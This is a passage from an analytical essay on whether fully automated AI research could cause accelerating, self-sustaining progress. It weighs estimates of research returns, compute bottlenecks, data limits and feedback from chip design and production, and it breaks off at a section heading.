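These findings show that ideas get harder to find (β is above zero), but not that r is below 1. For example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or about 21 times in all. The effective number of researchers grew 18-fold over the same period, which is just over four doublings. That gives an r of about 5, even though each researcher achieved only an eighteenth as much as before.

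For a crop whose yield only doubled while research grew sixfold, r would be about 0.4, so we can't determine r for AI software from other technologies. The figure for chips includes spending on both equipment and people, but Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower if only labour increases, as it would in a software-only loop.

### Estimates for AI software

Forethought's 2025 report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares the growth of software efficiency in several kinds of AI with the growth in the number of human researchers in the field.

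| Kind of AI | Period | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, training | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Image recognition, running | 2012–2017 | 15 months |
| Translation, training | Shorter | 4 to 6 months |
| Games (Dota and Go), training | Shorter | 25 days to 4 months |
| Language models, training | 2012–2023 | 8 months |
| Language models, running cost | From late 2021 | 3.6 months |

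Eth and Davidson rely mainly on the figures for language models. The training figure leaves out improvements made after pretraining, while the running-cost figure includes some savings from cheaper hardware, so they use six months for both. They conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster than the research effort behind it, which means r is probably above 1.

A rough check gives a similar answer. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the leading companies' total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If efficiency doubles every six months, it grows fourfold a year, and r is between 1.3 and 2. With the eight-month doubling time, r is between 0.95 and 1.5. The staffing and efficiency figures cover periods that don't match well, but the check shows how sensitive r is to a two-month difference in the doubling time.

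Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill fitted the standard equation to the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), their central values for r run from 1.2 to 1.9. They measured progress by training efficiency and research labour by the number of different people who had published papers in each field. Chan and colleagues give the 90 per cent intervals for the three fields:

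- 0.727 to 2.094
- 0.380 to 2.708
- 1.069 to 3.212

Two of the three intervals include values below 1, and the third barely excludes them. The three estimates also share a method, so any flaw in it probably affects all of them, and averaging won't remove it.

Ho and Whitfill also estimate r from the inputs AI companies use, rather than from published authors. Labour grows about 2.3-fold a year, computing hardware about 3.7-fold and software efficiency threefold. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort grows slightly faster than efficiency, and r is about 0.96. If compute then stopped growing, the return from adding labour alone would be a third of that. Compute may not limit research this severely, but the example shows that r can fall below 1 simply because the estimate counts more inputs.

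### How the estimates could be wrong

The most serious problem with estimates of r is that compute and software improved together. Some of the gains attributed to software may have come from larger training runs, or may appear only in larger runs. The estimate of r would then be too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips.

There is evidence that this happened. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) that better pretraining algorithms raised efficiency 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. For example, the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in little runs.

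If an estimate of r used the 2.5-fold rate, but researchers with fixed hardware could achieve only the 1.5-fold rate for the same effort, the correct r would be 44 per cent of the estimate. Ho and Whitfill's central values of 1.2 to 1.9 would then fall to roughly 0.5 to 0.8, and progress would slow after full automation instead of accelerating.

That may be too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they knew larger runs were coming. A company whose compute had stopped growing would have good reason to look for different algorithms, as university researchers with few chips already do. We can't tell from historical data how successful that search would be.

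Leaving out post-training has the opposite effect. It makes software progress look slower than it was, which makes the estimate of r too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for progress across all stages of development, compared with threefold for pretraining alone. If the same researchers produced all these gains, replacing the threefold figure with the 3.5-fold one would raise r by 14 per cent, and replacing it with the tenfold one would double r.

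Measuring research effort by counting authors in one field could bias the estimate of r in either direction, because the count leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas also improve AI. There is no bias if both groups grow at the same rate. If the uncounted group grows faster, the count understates the growth in effort and the estimate of r is too high; if it grows more slowly, the estimate is too low.

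Estimates of r may also be too low because they measure progress by training costs instead of running costs. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a language model of a given ability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Part of this drop comes from cheaper hardware, but much of it probably comes from better software. Making AI more capable might help research more than a proportional increase in the number of AIs, which would raise r further.

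The estimates also come from settings with much slower growth and far fewer researchers than full automation would bring. If λ falls as the workforce grows, the estimates are too high. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay arguing that friction will limit the loop, claims that more agents and compute bring more repetition and waste. Naam makes a similar case in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, using experiments with groups of agents. More agents solve many problems sooner, but the gain on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether.

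Cunningham and colleagues describe one such experiment, based on the public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each 1 per cent of extra speed from human contributors cost about $2,500. An AI agent's first improvements cost less, but it had nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run, but it suggests that running today's agents for longer is a poor substitute for more researchers, though better agents might not run out of ideas so soon.

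### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where anglers catch the easy fish in shallow water first and the rest are deeper and harder to fool. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face diminishing returns too, because these come from the problem and not from whoever is working on it. Even a small decline in productivity would become a large one over many cycles of self-improvement.

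Besides putting the burden of proof on the proponents, Thorstad gives other reasons to expect growth to slow:

- **Bottlenecks:** An algorithm is only as fast as its slowest part allows, so one step that resists improvement can hold up everything else. Some algorithms may already be close to the best possible.
- **Physical constraints:** Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
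- **Weak returns to computing power:** In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, exponential growth in compute has brought only linear gains in performance.

To illustrate the last point, Thorstad notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to hardware would have to say that computers became about 33 million times more intelligent.

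Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers pointed out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet helped to create the computer, while the average person created nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of the field, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but could not have done the same work.

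These criticisms of Chalmers are persuasive. The fishing argument is less decisive because, as Thorstad acknowledges, the standard equation already includes diminishing returns. The question is whether the workforce grows fast enough to make up for them. Thorstad uses chips as a leading example of declining productivity, but the same figures give an r of about 5, which means that if better chips had automatically supplied proportionally more chip designers, progress would have accelerated despite the decline.

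The other objections vary in strength. Physical constraints mainly affect hardware, so they don't stop a software-only loop. Whether gains look linear depends partly on the scale used to measure them, as with chess ratings. Bottlenecks are a more serious objection, because the standard equation assumes there are none.

Thorstad is also right that r may not stay constant, but an intelligence explosion wouldn't need it to stay constant for very long. At eight months per doubling, the training efficiency of language models doubled about 16 times between 2012 and 2023. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, a tenfold speed-up takes only another 8.5 doublings. Assuming a constant r over that range requires much less extrapolation than assuming it over the twelve orders of magnitude of software improvement that Forethought thinks might remain.

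### How close is the loop to sustaining itself?

Estimates of r describe what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is before then. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Companies could reach this point while people still did some of the research. A software-driven explosion requires such an acceleration, but the acceleration could run out before producing one.

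They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. The condition is

r × u × s > 1

Here r is still the return to research, but effort now includes compute as well as labour. The letter u stands for the proportional gain in research effort from one extra ECI point, and s for how strongly the score responds to better algorithms. The product measures the strength of one turn of the loop, in which better algorithms raise the score, a higher score raises research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms.

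Two of the three numbers come from existing data:

1. Training efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Staff and compute have also grown about threefold a year, so r is about 1.
2. Each tenfold increase in training compute has raised the ECI score by about 15 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, s is about 6.5.
3. The product is therefore above 1 only if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

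For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. If switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive, the acceleration would sustain itself.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its programming tool Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, the loop would have a bit less than 60 per cent of the strength it needs.

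Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. It also measures the uplift on people's own tasks, and labour is only one part of research. But 9 per cent is an average, and the researchers expect the gain per point to be rising, since a more capable model can take on more of the work. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent gain would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold.

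The threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency were growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, with the same growth in effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the average gain of 9 per cent. But research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower r again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

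In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call these estimates "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

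Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, is much more doubtful. In September 2026, Naam calculated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam expects very rapid progress and thinks AI will eventually improve itself without human help, but does not expect this to cause a runaway explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an essay by Noah Smith, sets out the four main parts of Naam's case. AI can still automate only short pieces of research. Each increase in capability should speed up research by less than the last. Continued acceleration would need exponentially more compute and money. And AI progress had shown no sign of speeding up when Naam wrote.

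In the formula used by Cunningham and colleagues, a loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. This means that an extra ECI point adds only about 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. It is possible to reach that range from published numbers in a few steps:

1. Older studies of the trade-off between better models and more computing suggest that, for research, one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI.
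2. Suppose that a company spends 10 per cent of its research budget on running AI. An extra point then raises total research effort by a tenth of that amount, or 1.5 to 3 per cent.
3. Multiplying by 6.5, with r equal to 1, gives a loop strength of about 0.1 to 0.2.

The 10 per cent is an illustration, because the companies do not publish this share, and a larger share could change the answer. If the higher trade-off figure is right, the loop would sustain itself once a company spent about half its research budget on running AI, but if the lower one is right, even the whole budget would barely be enough. Both trade-off figures rest on research from 2023.

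Surveys of uplift give another way to compare the two views. The table uses the same 16-point rise in ECI and values of r and s as before. One row assumes that uplift applies only to labour and that labour makes up a third of research effort, roughly the share of model development costs that one study attributed to researchers' pay.

| Uplift from AI | Research gain per ECI point | Loop strength | Times too weak |
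|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times, for all research | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 2 times, for all research | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4 times, for labour only | 3% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 1.4 times, for all research | 2% | 0.14 | 7.3 |

Anthropic's engineers reported the fourfold uplift, while technical workers in a METR survey reported between 1.4 and 2 times. Naam's range is therefore reasonable for the period since early 2025. The more optimistic result from Cunningham and colleagues depends on treating a large, self-reported uplift as if it applied to all of research.

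The best reply to Naam is that a weak loop today is little evidence of how strong the loop would be after full automation. In his October essay, Naam describes the conclusion as being about "today's feedback loop". While AI does only part of the research, an improvement in AI speeds up only that part. Once AI does all of it, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the whole workforce, and the strength of the loop is r, provided compute does not limit it. By Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, that would be 1.2 to 1.9, well above any value in the table.

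Naam answers that returns would still diminish even if AI did all the research and coding. That is true, but the question is still whether r is above 1. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with chips, this could be true whether r is above or below 1.

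The change from a weak loop to a strong one could also be fast. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, points out that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics by 2026. Patel expects AI research to follow the same path, because progress there also depends on persistently trying many promising ideas. The comparison is encouraging for the software loop, but a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas testing an idea about training may take thousands of chips.

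## Would a fixed supply of computing hardware stop the loop?

A software-only loop adds AI researchers without adding the chips they need to run experiments. If a company suddenly gained a million AI researchers but no new hardware, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for access to chips.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls compute bottlenecks the best objection to a software-driven intelligence explosion. Good planning would get more out of each chip, but only up to a point. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, so each one would eventually need more experiments than the last, and progress on the same chips would slow.

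The supply of hardware isn't fixed. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than that after full automation, so the objection would still apply.

### How well can labour replace compute?

The standard growth equation has only one research input, labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace it with a combination of labour and compute that economists call a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

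F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is useful research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, L is labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per worker.

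When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, like bakers and ovens. A bakery with one oven gains little from a tenth baker. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ · L^(1−γ).

Suppose K and L both start at 1 and γ is ½, so F is also 1. Labour then grows to 100 while compute stays at 1.

- If σ is 2, F = (½ + ½ × √100)² = 5.5², or about 30.
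- If σ is ½, F = 1 / (½ + ½ × 1/100), or about 1.98.

With a fixed supply of computing hardware, a hundred-fold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 30 if labour is a good substitute for hardware, but less than doubles it if labour is a poor substitute. In the second case, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double research effort.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
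|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI made the objection precise by borrowing an elasticity of 0.7, which economists had estimated for labour and capital in US manufacturing. They argued that a software-only acceleration would then die out before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson calculates that progress could then be at most about six times as fast as today. Other economic estimates would put the maximum between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

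### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu derive two conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware. Labour has to be a good enough substitute for compute, and AI has to improve fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of new ideas. How fast is enough depends on σ. In the notation of the standard equation, where r is λ/β:

| Elasticity | Growth keeps accelerating if |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r > 1 |
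| σ equal to 1 | (1−γ) × r > 1 |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

If σ is above 1, compute eventually stops mattering and the usual condition applies. If σ is 1, only labour's share of the research, γ, counts. With γ at ½, r would have to be above 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for AI software.

If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the software improves. In that case a fixed team of humans would produce an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The acceleration could still be large before it ended, since with σ at 0.83, research effort could grow up to 32-fold.

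They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database and the price of compute from chip rental rates. Some of the wages came from financial statements, and they estimated the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources.

The method infers σ from how companies responded to prices. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If σ is 2.58, a company will use six times as much compute per worker, so it will spend three times as much on compute relative to labour. If σ is ½, it will use only 1.4 times as much, and compute's share of spending will fall.

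Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it. That suggests compute and labor are substitutes. The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. These experiments became more expensive because the largest runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. If compute gets ten times cheaper while the largest run gets a hundred times bigger, an experiment at a fixed fraction of that size costs ten times as much. The companies spent more on these experiments even as the price rose, as they would if they couldn't do without them. In this version, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate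 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

| Data used | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

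Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. However, the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which would make labour and compute complements even in the more favourable version. With a standard error of 0.10, the true value could also easily be 1.

Neither version is reliable. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The other version uses a very weak estimate of research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they assumed that research compute was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fitted, so part of the close fit is automatic.

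### Why better algorithms may not be enough

More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips, which seems to solve the problem. In Whitfill and Wu's second version it doesn't. They define the number of near-frontier experiments as

E = x × research compute / training compute

where x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000.

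Suppose a company has ten times the research compute needed to train its largest model, so it can run ten full-size experiments. A new algorithm then doubles training efficiency. The research chips can do twice as much, but the next large model will also be twice as big in effective terms because it uses the same algorithm. The company can still run only ten experiments at the new full size.

It could get twenty by continuing to work on models as capable as today's. Davidson's reply depends on this possibility. If doubling efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1.

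But to get better researchers as well as more of them, the company would eventually have to train a more capable model, and the methods it had perfected on the old model might not work as well on the new one.

### Can small experiments replace large ones?

In a guest essay for Epoch AI, Josephson says the main disagreement is over whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, the size ratio between the large and small models, x, doesn't affect the outcome if it stays constant. But if AI researchers could keep raising x, they could run more and more useful experiments on fixed hardware. Each tenfold increase would require results to carry over across another factor of ten in size.

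Forethought's note offers some historical evidence that this is possible. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell. Algorithmic progress didn't slow, as it should have if it depended on those experiments.

This is good evidence against an elasticity close to zero, but weaker evidence against one of 0.7 or 0.8, because the number of researchers was growing at the same time. Some of the measured progress also depended on larger training runs, and Epoch AI suggests that a few scale-dependent changes might account for much of it.

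Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving A further, to 1,000, adds nothing, because the company doesn't have enough compute to benefit from the better algorithms. The limit comes from the final training run, so unlimited experiments wouldn't remove it.

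AI researchers could also use less compute by choosing experiments better, finding bugs before a run starts and stopping unpromising runs early. Most of the evidence on how much this would help is researchers' guesses, which *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* collects. In one set of interviews, AI researchers thought they would make 40 per cent slower progress with a tenth of the compute. If another tenfold cut had the same effect, each researcher would work at 36 per cent of the original speed with a hundredth of the compute. A hundred times as many researchers sharing the same chips would then make 36 times as much progress, if they never duplicated one another's work.

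In another survey, five researchers guessed how much faster overall AI progress would be if each human researcher were replaced by 30 equally able AIs thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. Their guesses ranged from 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. The report converts this average into a tenfold speed-up for software by assuming that software accounts for half of all progress. In the production function with γ at ½, a tenfold gain from 900 times the labour implies that σ is about 0.83. If these guesses are right, software progress could accelerate greatly with fixed compute, but only by a factor of up to about 32.

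Davidson and Houlden's model in that report assumes that σ is 1 and accounts for fixed hardware by lowering r. They lower it from about 4 to 3 because the compute for experiments would stop growing, and then to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new, larger scales of hardware to explore for easy improvements. The second reduction is based on data from image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 16 months at a fixed level of performance but every 9 months on a measure without that restriction. Fixed hardware therefore more than halves their estimate of r, and a further adjustment lowers it to 1.2, just above the threshold.

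### How far can economic estimates stretch?

Davidson also doubts that elasticities from manufacturing apply to AI research. The studies that estimated them typically compare cases where the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two. Full automation could change that ratio by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

The studies also measure the effect of adding workers to a factory, not of making its workers more intelligent or faster at thinking. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median estimate was a factor of six. Better researchers would still need some experiments, but they might need far fewer.

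Elasticity estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that companies can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers at first, but eventually reorganise production around them. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

The argument about extrapolation also applies to a high elasticity, since there is no evidence for one over such a range either. Davidson's preferred range for σ, about 0.83 to 1, relies mainly on a judgement that a maximum speed-up below tenfold is implausibly low, given how much unlimited, very capable researchers could do, but a sceptic could accept a maximum that low.

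Within this range, Davidson expects compute to matter little at first and much more once labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the formula already shows a difference at a thousand times the labour, where it gives about 10 times the effort if σ is 0.83 and 32 times if σ is 1. Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

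### How companies divide their compute

Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs, which produce the models that a company releases. This does not match Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research used a third as much compute as training, probably because the two sources define "training" differently.

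*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had recently gone public. The rest of the compute goes to experiments, generating synthetic data, and training models that the companies never release. Epoch AI notes that both companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, although one might expect companies that are catching up to copy the leaders' methods and skip much of this research.

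Heavy spending on experiments shows that companies find them valuable, but it doesn't reveal the elasticity. A company would spend heavily whether experiments were indispensable or a cheap replacement for scarce researchers.

OpenAI's median researcher spent close to nothing per day on AI labour in February 2026, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. If 3,000 researchers each spent $600 every day for a year, the total would be about $660 million, or 1.3 per cent of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. The true share could be much higher, because a few heavy users can raise the average far above the median. But on these figures, OpenAI could use several times as much AI labour before it had to cut its experiments noticeably.

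Full automation would be different. Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of AI researchers on OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10¹³ tokens (pieces of text) a day. They assume a day of expert work takes about 500,000 tokens, which gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. Running that many would take all the chips that run OpenAI's models, including those that serve its customers. As software improved, the company could run the same workforce on fewer chips and use the rest for experiments. But if experiments already had half the chips, this shift could at most double the number of experiments.

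Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This would measure the elasticity directly but would be expensive. Companies could make it cheaper by varying AI labour instead of human labour. They could also ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice both. If doubling either one alone barely helped but doubling both helped much more, labour and compute would be strong complements.

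### Data as a second fixed input

A company can also run short of data. Language models learn mostly from text written by people, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People can write worked examples for models to imitate, but they may struggle to do so for models that are better than any human expert.

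This could affect the software loop directly, because much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may really be better data. Epoch AI thinks most of it might be. A company can't keep improving its data indefinitely by removing bad text from a training set, but it can more easily keep producing new exercises for post-training, which Cunningham and colleagues expect AI could help design.

Models can also produce their own training data. In mathematics and programming, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks which ones succeed, and the model learns from the results. The supply of problems and attempts can grow without more human text. But generating and checking the attempts takes compute, so a company with fixed hardware would partly exchange a shortage of data for a shortage of chips.

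AI research is well suited to this method because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. Biology is much less suitable. If checking a piece of code takes ten seconds, one machine can check about 60,000 attempts in a week. A week-long cell experiment gives one round of results, which may be noisy, and repeating it costs money. Progress in medicine could therefore still depend on the speed of laboratories.

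Better algorithms might also let models learn more from the same data. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* compares language models with the human brain, which has about 10¹⁴ connections. A person who takes in one observation a second would take in about a billion in thirty years. A common rule for training language models efficiently calls for about 20 tokens of data for each adjustable number in the model. Under that rule, a model with as many adjustable numbers as the brain has connections would need about two million times as much data as the person takes in. The comparison is crude, since the eyes alone take in far more than one item a second, but it suggests that models could learn from much less data.

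Working out how to do so may take a major breakthrough. Cunningham and colleagues think AI agents might remain worse at making such breakthroughs than at raising scores on existing tests, although an agent might also make a breakthrough while trying to raise a score.

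## What changes if AI also speeds up chip-making and energy supply?

If a software-only loop stalled because a company ran short of chips, the stall would last only until the company got more or better chips, and AI can help with both.

### The chip-design loop

One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. AI systems propose a better circuit, a better connection between chips and memory, or a better manufacturing process.
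2. Engineers and AI systems simulate the design and look for faults.
3. A fabrication plant, or fab, prints the circuits on silicon in many layers, and a packaging plant joins the finished chips to their memory.
4. Data centres install the chips, which then train and run the next AI systems.

The first two steps happen mostly on computers, so more AI labour could shorten them a lot. The other two would still take months or longer. An existing fab can often make a new circuit, but a new manufacturing process may need machines that nobody has built yet.

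Suppose a new generation of chips takes two years, half for design and half for manufacture and installation. If AI finished the design in a day, the next generation would still take about a year, so chips would improve at most twice as fast unless each generation also improved more on the last. At present, the same money buys about 1.35 times as much computing each year as it did the year before. Doubling the pace would raise that to about 1.8 times, still far below the roughly sixfold yearly gain from software.

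Better chips also take time to come into use. If a company replaces a fifth of its chips each year and buys no others, a new chip that is twice as fast gives it only 20 per cent more computing power in the first year than the old chip would have. If the company is tripling its number of chips, the same improvement gives it 67 per cent more. The design loop therefore has the most effect when chip production is growing quickly.

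### The chip-production loop

A company needs money to make more chips, and AI can help earn it. The money pays for a fab, and the fab needs lithography machines, which use light to print the circuits. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced kind. The finished chips need memory, packaging, a data centre and electricity before they can run AI.

The table gives typical times for some of these steps. The times for equipment and factories come from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, an analysis of how fast an automated economy could grow. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reports the times for power, which come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an organization that advises governments on energy.

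| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Delivery of standard machinery | Weeks |
| Delivery of specialised equipment | Up to a year or more |
| Building a factory | One to two years |
| Building a renewable power plant | One to five years |
| Building transmission lines | Three to five times as long as the power plant |

Companies can do much of this work in parallel, so the total delay depends on the slowest chain of steps. If a data centre takes two years to build and its power line takes six, the data centre will stand idle for four years.

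### How two weak loops can make a strong one

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive (technological feedback) and higher output pays for more research (economic feedback). Every field also has diminishing returns. Growth becomes explosive, which here means faster than exponential, if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome them.

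A much smaller model, with only software and chips, is enough to see why the combination matters. Let S be the quality of AI software and H the computing power of each chip, and keep the number of chips fixed. After full automation, the amount of AI labour is proportional to S × H, because better software and faster chips both let a company run more AI researchers. Each technology then follows the standard equation:

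(dS/dt) / S = (S·H)^λ / S^β

(dH/dt) / H = (S·H)^λ / H^β

The values of λ and β can differ between the two. For growth to stay steady, the top and bottom of each fraction must grow equally fast. This means that software has to supply a share r_S of the combined growth in S × H, and chips a share r_H, where each r is λ/β for that technology. The two shares must add up to 1. If r_S and r_H add up to more than that, growth speeds up, so the condition for acceleration is

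r_S + r_H > 1

Suppose r is 0.6 for both technologies and λ is 1. Each doubling then takes 59 per cent longer than the last if only one of them improves, but 21 per cent less time if both improve together.

| Doubling | Months if one improves alone | Months if both improve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 19 | 9.5 |
| Third | 30 | 7.6 |
| Fourth | 48 | 6 |

Economic feedback adds a third term in the same way. If a 1 per cent rise in AI labour earned enough to expand the stock of chips by 0.3 per cent, the two values of r would need to add up to only 0.7.

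In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and his co-authors find that full automation of software research, with only 5 per cent automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. The small model suggests how so little automation elsewhere could matter. If AI does 5 per cent of chip research, people's effort on the rest stays constant, and the two combine as labour and compute do when σ is 1, then only a twentieth of r_H counts. The history of chips suggests an r_H of about 5, so this would add 0.25 to a software r of 0.8, for a total of 1.05, just above the threshold.

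But r for chips would be lower if only labour increased. If r for chips were 2, the total would be 0.9 and progress would slow. The small model also assumes that a better chip helps with research immediately, so it can be used to tell whether growth would accelerate, but not when.

Bottlenecks could also hold back growth. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. That may be harder in a chip factory than in software, because many of the remaining factory tasks need robots.

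### The order of the loops

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at roughly 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These are judgements with only qualitative explanations. Chip production, the loop judged most likely to keep accelerating, is also the slowest.

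There is good reason to expect this, because software progress depends on new ideas, while a fully automated industry can grow by building more of the same machines. Its growth would be exponential even with no new ideas, and any improvement to the machines could make it faster than exponential. Trammell and Korinek similarly find, in a review of the economics of full automation, that automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, whereas automating research alone might not.

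The delays suggest that software would accelerate first, followed by chip design and then chip production. If software progress faded after a year for lack of compute, the company could still use its much-improved AI systems to work on chips and factories. Software progress could pick up again as the new hardware arrived, so a compute bottleneck could delay a second period of rapid growth by several years without preventing it.

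### How fast could an automated industry double?

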